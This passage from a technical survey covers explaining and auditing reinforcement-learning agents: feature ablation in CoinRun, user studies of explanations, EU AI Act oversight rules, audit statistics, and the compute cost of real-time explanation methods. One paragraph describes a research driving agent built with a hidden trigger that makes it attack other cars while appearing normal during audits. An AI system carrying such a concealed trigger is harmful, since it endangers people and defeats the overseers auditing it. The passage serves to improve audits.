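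If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without affecting much else. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the weights of the next layer. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activations, and the edit subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v:

a′ = a − [(a · v) / (v · v)] v

In practice, v was close to a single channel, so this was almost the same as disconnecting that channel. They tested the original network and each edited version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed because of each obstacle, with a final row for the original network playing a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws:

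| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the predicted effect. Removing the buzzsaw feature increased buzzsaw failures by a factor of 34 and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged. Removing the other feature also increased failures caused by enemies moving right, from 12 levels to 97. This is probably because enemies can change direction after the agent has failed to notice them.

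The features came from attributions to the value function, which a PPO agent does not use to choose actions, but in this network the value function and the policy shared every layer except the last, so the edit affected both. The failures show that the policy also used the buzzsaw feature, which the attributions alone could not show.

Removing the feature only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while removing the feature raised it by 12, or 39% of that increase. Repeated editing achieved at most about 50% blindness without harming other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface had not identified.

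The method also depended on varied training. Two researchers judged what percentage of features in each network were interpretable, and their average was 84% for networks trained on 100,000 levels and 20% for those trained on 100. These judgements were subjective, and for one of the 100-level networks, one researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The networks trained on 100 levels also failed more than a third of new levels, so if the pattern holds, the agents that most need an audit may be the hardest to interpret.

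### How well people find flaws with explanations

Hilton and colleagues were experts examining their own network. Other researchers have tested whether people who are not machine-learning experts can use explanations to find flaws. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* describes one such study, which had 60 participants and used the Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship.

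Participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which agent they thought was malfunctioning and what that agent could not see. They then studied 20 screenshots, each paired with an altered version in which the agent would act differently, and answered the same questions again. A neural network generated the altered images for half the participants. The others saw the closest match from 25 million recorded frames.

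| Images shown | Found the flawed agent, before and after | Identified the flaw, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by a network | 57% → 90% | 0% → 60% |
| Closest recorded frame | 63% → 47% | 0% → 17% |

Practice alone cannot explain the first group's improvement, because the second group had the same practice and did not get better at finding the agent. The second group's fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant. The recorded frames were real, but they often differed from the original screenshot in so many ways that participants could not tell which difference mattered. Even so, every participant in both groups called the explanations useful.

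A real audit would be harder. These participants knew that one of two agents was faulty and chose the fault from a list of four. The researchers also adjusted the image generator for the flawed agent to make its changes easier to see.

Results were much weaker when people had to identify an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

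| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% |

Only the video beat chance for every goal. People using the reward forecast did better than chance overall because they recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which was the only one with negative forecast rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy with the forecast was close to guessing. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only about 24% of those were right.

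The study did not compare the explanations with ordinary footage of each agent. The successful explanation was a video of the agent playing, so most of the benefit may have come from simply watching the agent. Auditors should probably watch the agent before using anything more elaborate.

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, asked 270 people which of two navigation agents was safer when something interfered with the agents' actions. One agent had a safety mechanism that replaced risky actions. Participants saw estimates of reward and risk at individual moments, a graph summarising the policy, or both. On average, 70% of those who saw the estimates chose the safer agent, compared with 84% of those who saw the graph and 81% of those who saw both, so adding the estimates to the graph brought no clear benefit. Participants had also watched one agent fail and the other succeed, so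 many could have answered correctly without any explanation.

### Explanation and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, listed as in force on EUR-Lex, requires organisations to address this kind of overconfidence, among other risks, in systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires human overseers to be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the system's role in the decision. None of these articles prescribes a particular explanation method. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk obligations, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*,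 by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists full roll-out as expected by 2 August 2028.

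### Why a clean audit is weak evidence

An audit may miss a fault because it is rare. The original CoinRun agent lost to left-moving enemies in 0.16% of levels, so an auditor who watched 500 levels would have had a 45% chance of seeing no such failure. If n independent episodes contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 deliveries without a failure, that limit is 0.3%, or six failures a day in a warehouse that makes 2,000 deliveries a day.

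Even this limit applies only to situations like those in the test. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that has learned to seek the coin and one that has learned to run to the end behave alike. Feature attributions and failure rates on ordinary levels cannot reliably distinguish them. When researchers later moved the coin, a CoinRun agent still headed for the end.

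A fault can also depend on an unusual combination of circumstances. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that the researchers built to try to hit other cars after a trigger event, such as being in a certain lane beside another car, and to behave normally until then. An auditor who never recreated the trigger would see only normal driving, and even accurate explanations of those episodes would not reveal the fault.

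A clean audit is more reassuring when the audit is more likely to detect a real fault. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a policy has a serious fault. If the audit detects 90% of such faults and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4%. If it detects only 40%, the chance is still about 20%. An auditor can estimate the detection rate by having a colleague plant faults in copies of the policy without revealing what they are. The estimate is likely to be too high if the planted faults are simpler than real ones, or if the auditor searches harder because they know there are faults to find.

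## The cost of explaining a policy in real time

A robot that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each. An explanation method that works well in an audit, where the auditor can spend hours on each of a few incidents, may be far too slow to run alongside the robot. Much of this problem disappears if nobody needs the explanation before the robot acts.

### What an explanation costs

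Some methods require the engineer to train an explainer once. RICE, for example, shortens only this training. Every method also takes computing time for each explanation, and some methods delay the control loop, the cycle in which the controller reads its sensors, chooses an action and carries it out.

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, split the time for one cycle into three parts:

T_total = T_inf + T_xai + T_comm

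These are the times for running the model, computing the explanation (T_xai) and passing messages. T_xai delays the action only if the controller waits for the explanation before acting. Even if the controller acts first, an explainer on the same processor can still slow it down. On a 5G test network, use of the graphics processor rose from about 63% without explanations to 73% with a gradient method and an estimated 86% with SHAP.

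### When the explanation has to come first

An explanation must come before the action only if a person or program will use it to decide whether the action goes ahead. An operator who approves network changes needs the explanation before approving them. A taxi passenger can wait a second to learn why the car braked, and an accident investigator can work from logs.

Robots often have little time left to compute explanations. The robot in *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) took an average of 28.07 ms to compute its actions in a task with a control period of 33.3 ms, and 37.62 ms in a task with a period of 50 ms, leaving about 5 and 12 ms. This robot had more time because it computed 16 or 24 steps of actions at once, but a controller with the same timings that computes each action separately would have to produce any explanation in the 5 or 12 ms left.

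Explaining a robot's actions in real time can worsen its performance even when the explanation fits within the control period, the time between actions. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that acts every 100 ms, with about 35 ms of delay from its sensors and data processing and 5 ms from its policy. When the researchers increased the policy's delay to 60 ms, the robot's movements became jittery and its performance fell substantially, although the total delay of about 95 ms was still shorter than the control period. Delaying each action by 55 ms to explain it would probably have the same effect.

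*Physical AI* (2026) adds that the longest delay measured in a benchmark is not a guaranteed upper limit, and that time-critical work may need its own thread or processor.

Explanations in words are slower still. *VLAD* (2025), a driving system built on a vision-language model, took about 3 seconds to write a long explanation and 0.8 seconds to write a short one. At 50 km/h, a car travels 42 metres in 3 seconds. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an explanation only when the car has a clear safety reason to act against the passenger's request, such as slowing down after the passenger asked to go faster. But it calls a language model at every step to decide whether to explain. A simple rule that compares the request with the car's acceleration would take almost no computation.

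### A budget for 30 features

Suppose the warehouse robot's state has 30 features and each query of its policy takes 10 microseconds. That speed is realistic only for a tiny network. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) measured 10 to 83 microseconds on a small device, depending on the network's size. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a policy with two layers of 64 units took about 50 microseconds on a robot's onboard computer.

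Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the features, and 30 features have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, subsets. The table also gives times for a policy that takes 5 ms per query, like the image-based one above:

| Method | Policy queries | Time at 10 microseconds | Time at 5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one query per subset | 1.07 billion | 3 hours | 62 days |
| Exact, 100 background states per subset | 107 billion | 12 days | 17 years |
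| 2,000 sampled subsets, 100 background states each | 200,000 | 2 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Trained explainer | None | One forward pass | One forward pass |

The three-hour estimate is a minimum because it assumes the missing features are filled in only once for each subset. Filling them in from each of 100 recorded states, called background states, and averaging the results takes 100 times as long.

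Sampling makes the calculation feasible but introduces random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many samples, or 8 seconds instead of 2. Running queries in batches reduces the time. In Basaran and Dressler's test, 16 SHAP samples at 5.2 ms each would have taken 83 ms one after another, but the whole explanation took about 15 ms.

Exact Shapley values are also impractical to calculate in power systems. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for carbon emissions among parts of an electricity network. The exact calculation takes more than 100,000 minutes (about 69 days) for 31 parts. A trained neural network estimated the values for 1,951 parts in 3.17 minutes.

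### Training an explainer in advance

Beechey and Şimşek call their amortised method FastSVERL. To explain behaviour, it first trains a network to estimate v(C), the probability of an action when only the features in C are known. The network's input is a state with each hidden feature replaced by an impossible value, and its target is the probability that the policy gives the action in the complete state. Different complete states can look identical once features are hidden, so the network minimises its error by predicting the action's average probability across them, which is v(C).

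A second network then learns the Shapley values themselves. Its estimate for feature i is φ̂ᵢ, and training minimises

E | v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ |²

where the sum runs over the features in C, ∅ is the empty set, and E is an average over states, actions and subsets. The program draws very small and very large subsets more often, to match the weights in the Shapley formula. With enough training and a flexible enough network, the minimum gives the exact values after one correction, which adds an equal share of any shortfall to every feature.

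For example, direction and distance at the first road junction should each get 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If the network outputs 0.30 and 0.16, the correction adds 0.02 to each, giving 0.32 and 0.18. These add up to 0.5 but are still split wrongly, so a correct total is no evidence that an amortised explanation is accurate.

Once trained, the explainer needs one forward pass per explanation. The correction adds little computation, because the controller has already computed the action's probability and the program can store v(∅). Explaining outcomes requires another network during training to learn the expected return when the agent acts without some of the features.

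In a small version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek could calculate the exact values, and all the networks reached an average squared error below 0.01. A network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values, so errors accumulated.

In a grid world whose size they could vary, the number of training updates grew with the number of states but hardly changed with the number of features when the number of states stayed the same. Much larger versions of Mastermind did not follow even the first pattern:

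| Features | States, at least | Updates for v(C) | Updates for Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

One possible reason is that a trained agent visits only a small fraction of these states. Nobody can calculate the exact values at this scale, so the figures show when training settled but not how accurate the explanations are.

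The 30-feature case needed about 2.07 million updates in total, but Beechey and Şimşek did not record how long the updates took. If each update took 1 ms, training would take about 35 minutes, roughly the time needed to compute 1,000 explanations by sampling at 2 seconds each. Sampling therefore suits an engineer who wants to explain 50 decisions, and training an explainer is better for explaining every decision.

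A version that needs less computation skips the first network. It picks one recorded state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability there in place of an estimate of v(C). In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training and was as accurate as training on exact values. However, it needs records that contain matching states, so it is poorly suited to continuous readings.

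### When the policy changes faster than its explainer

An amortised explainer describes the policy it learned from, so it has to keep training if the policy keeps changing. Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent and its explainer together in the small Mastermind game, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 explainer updates for each policy update, and measured the error in the explanations of the agent's value estimates.

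With 1 or 2 explainer updates per policy update, the error rose sharply just as the agent's return was improving fastest, but it stayed relatively low with 10 or 50. Engineers often most want an explanation when behaviour is changing quickly, which is when a lagging explainer is least reliable. Keeping up takes a lot of compute, because the explainer may need ten times as many updates as the policy.

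The data can also be out of date. An explainer trained on states that earlier versions of the agent visited was less accurate than one trained on states from the current version. Giving more weight to actions that the current policy favours reduced the error, but the explainer trained on older states was still less accurate.

Replacing a model all at once causes a similar problem. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested whether explanations made for a fraud detector still applied after the detector was retrained on later data. The test replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the new detector's score changed. The old explanations still identified relevant features but were consistently less faithful than new ones. Fraud detectors do not choose actions as policies do, but it still makes sense to label every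 explanation with the version number of the policy it describes, and to stop showing live explanations after a policy update until someone has rechecked the explainer.

### SIA's explanations from stored behaviour

Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) make *SIA* fast by recording what an agent does and looking up the record. They presented the system at INFOCOM, a networking conference, and tested it on agents that control video streaming, schedule users on a large antenna array, and divide a mobile network's capacity among types of traffic. Some of these agents also receive forecasts of network conditions.

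SIA first turns each measurement into a short description. If throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 megabits per second, which is high by recent standards, and the forecast is falling, the description is "increasing, high, dropping". With three directions, five levels and three trends, there are at most 45 possible descriptions for each measurement. For each description, SIA stores how often the agent took each action.

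The influence score of measurement k is

IS_k = D(P_k ‖ P_∅) × δ

P_k gives the agent's past action frequencies under the measurement's current description. P_∅ is the average of these frequencies over all measurements, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P_k and P_∅. The factor δ is higher when the agent's action is close to the most common one under the current description.

SIA took 0.65 ms on average to produce an explanation, compared with 141 ms for SHAP and 159 ms for LIME. It took about 0.10 ms to produce the descriptions, 0.27 ms to update the records and 0.28 ms to compute the score. The controller's loop lasts one second, so all three methods would fit. SIA's speed matters more in faster loops. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) gives a range of 10 ms to 1 second for explanations that accompany actions in this kind of controller, and recommends running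 computationally heavy ones offline.

SIA computes scores without querying the policy network, which limits how faithful they can be. If workers and yellow stripes always appear together in the warehouse robot's records, both have the same action frequencies and therefore the same score, even though the robot responds only to the stripes. SIA also keeps separate records for each measurement, so they cannot show when an agent responds to a combination, such as lowering video quality only when the buffer is low and throughput is falling.

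The baseline can also mislead. Suppose a video agent lowers its bitrate in 60% of all decisions, in 90% of those with a low buffer, and in 60% of those with steady throughput. Steady throughput gives no information about the action, because 60% is the agent's usual rate. But if these are the only two measurements, P_∅ is 75%, and when the agent lowers its bitrate, the buffer scores 0.072 and throughput scores 0.054. Throughput would score zero if each measurement were compared with the agent's overall action frequencies instead.

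Jabbari and colleagues describe one sequence as a clear causal chain. A group of users received less data, the influence score for that measurement rose to nearly 0.8, and the agent then gave the group more capacity. The sequence fits their account, but they did not vary that measurement alone to see whether the agent would respond.

### The faults SIA found and the gains that followed

SIA's summaries of behaviour over many decisions exposed a fault in the antenna scheduler's reward. Half the reward was for data sent and half for fairness, which the designers measured by applying Jain's index to the total data each user had received so far. As those totals grow, the index responds less and less to new decisions. If the first 10 units sent to two users all go to one of them, the index is 0.5. If each user has already received 1,000 units, sending the next 10 to one of them lowers the index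 only from 1 to 0.99998. Once the totals are large, the fairness half of the reward hardly affects what the agent learns.

Jabbari and colleagues noticed the problem because the agent's most common action, giving everything to the users with the best signal, earned an average reward of 0.73, while giving them 85% earned 0.80. These averages are not directly comparable, because users from more than one group were present in only 17% of time steps. In those steps, the agent took capacity from the best group 72% of the time, which caused interference. The paper does not report retraining the agent with a corrected reward, so the gains it reports come from other changes.

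One change repaired the video agent's inputs. The agent received eight bandwidth values (three past, one current and four forecast) and eight throughput values (seven past and one current). Its actions depended most on bandwidth one and two steps ahead, and on throughput two steps ago. Bandwidth two steps ahead and throughput two steps ago are both sixth in their lists, so the agent may have learned to rely on the sixth position regardless of which time step it represented.

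After the researchers gave the inputs the same time structure, the agent's average bitrate was 9.0% higher and its reward 3.4% higher than those of an agent without forecasts. The faulty version's gains were 1.8% and 1.7%. But the new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay and used a different forecasting model, so the change in time structure may not account for the whole improvement.

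SIA can also replace an agent's action with another that, according to its records, earned at least 3% more in similar conditions. The replacement takes 0.33 ms. Without retraining, this raised the reward by 25.7% for the agent that divides network capacity and by 12.0% for the antenna scheduler. These gains show that the records are useful for control, but they do not show that the influence scores explain the agents' own choices. The scheduler's gain is also hard to interpret because its reward function was the faulty one.

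### Measured overheads in driving and docking

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, measured the cost of explaining a driving planner, which learned from human driving and written rules instead of by reinforcement learning. For each planned path, the explanation shows how strongly six rules, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit, would push the path to change. The researchers computed this exactly from gradients, then trained a small extra network to predict it:

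| Set-up | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 251 ms |
| Planner with trained explainer | 246 ms |
| Planner with exact explanation | 465 ms |
| Trained explainer alone, on stored states | 8 ms |
| Exact explanation alone, on stored states | 63 ms |

Attaching an explainer cannot make the planner run faster, so the 5 ms difference must come from variation between measurements. The exact method took 63 ms on stored states but added 214 ms to the running planner, which is a good reason to time explanations inside the complete system. The trained explainer was also somewhat less accurate, naming the same dominant rule as the exact method in only 71% to 72% of cases.

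*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) describes running a surrogate tree in parallel with a PPO policy that docks a simulated ship. Each of the tree's 681 leaves holds a linear formula, so the program can read off each input's contribution immediately. The tree's five control outputs differed from the policy's by an average of 8% to 9% of their range, and the largest errors usually occurred far from the harbour. Because the tree and the policy both run at every step, the system could compare their outputs and withhold the explanation whenever they differ too much.

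In their network tests, Basaran and Dressler explained a traffic predictor that took about 5.2 ms to run. Reading its attention weights added 0.6 ms, and computing integrated gradients added 2.8 ms. They call attention the least faithful method, but in their own paired comparison SHAP trails integrated gradients by more than attention does, so it is unclear what benefit SHAP's extra running time would bring.

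*FAROS* (2026) explains its network controller's decisions outside the control loop. The controller takes about 1.75 ms per decision, and a separate audit applied SHAP to 1,500 decisions. When the researchers randomised the network's parameters, the new feature rankings still correlated with the originals at 0.72 to 0.83. The paper therefore treats the attributions as descriptive, not as faithful explanations, even though the audit had no time limit.

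### Choosing between live, sampled and offline explanation

| Type | When to use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Live: a trained explainer, a surrogate or stored statistics | A person or program needs the explanation before the action or immediately after it | It fits the time left in the slowest cycles, matches the current policy version, and has passed checks against a slower method |
| Sampled: a few thousand subsets per decision | Someone can wait seconds or minutes, or a live explainer needs checking | It runs on a separate processor, with enough samples for repeated runs to agree |
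| Offline: large samples, exact calculation or reruns in a simulator | Audits, incidents and decisions about repairs | The logs contain the complete input, the action, the policy version and any random numbers, and the simulator can restart from saved states |

If an explanation is late, the controller should normally act without it. But when the action needs approval, the designer has to choose a safe default, such as stopping, in case the explanation is late.

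The warehouse robot makes 20 decisions a second using 30 features. Explaining each decision by sampling takes 2 seconds of processor time, so explaining all of them this way would keep 40 processors busy. A trained explainer could cover every decision instead, while one spare processor recalculates the explanation for one decision in every 1,000 by sampling. This check would run every 50 seconds and use 4% of the processor's time. If the two methods' explanations start to differ more than they did in testing, the engineer should turn off the live display and investigate from the logs.
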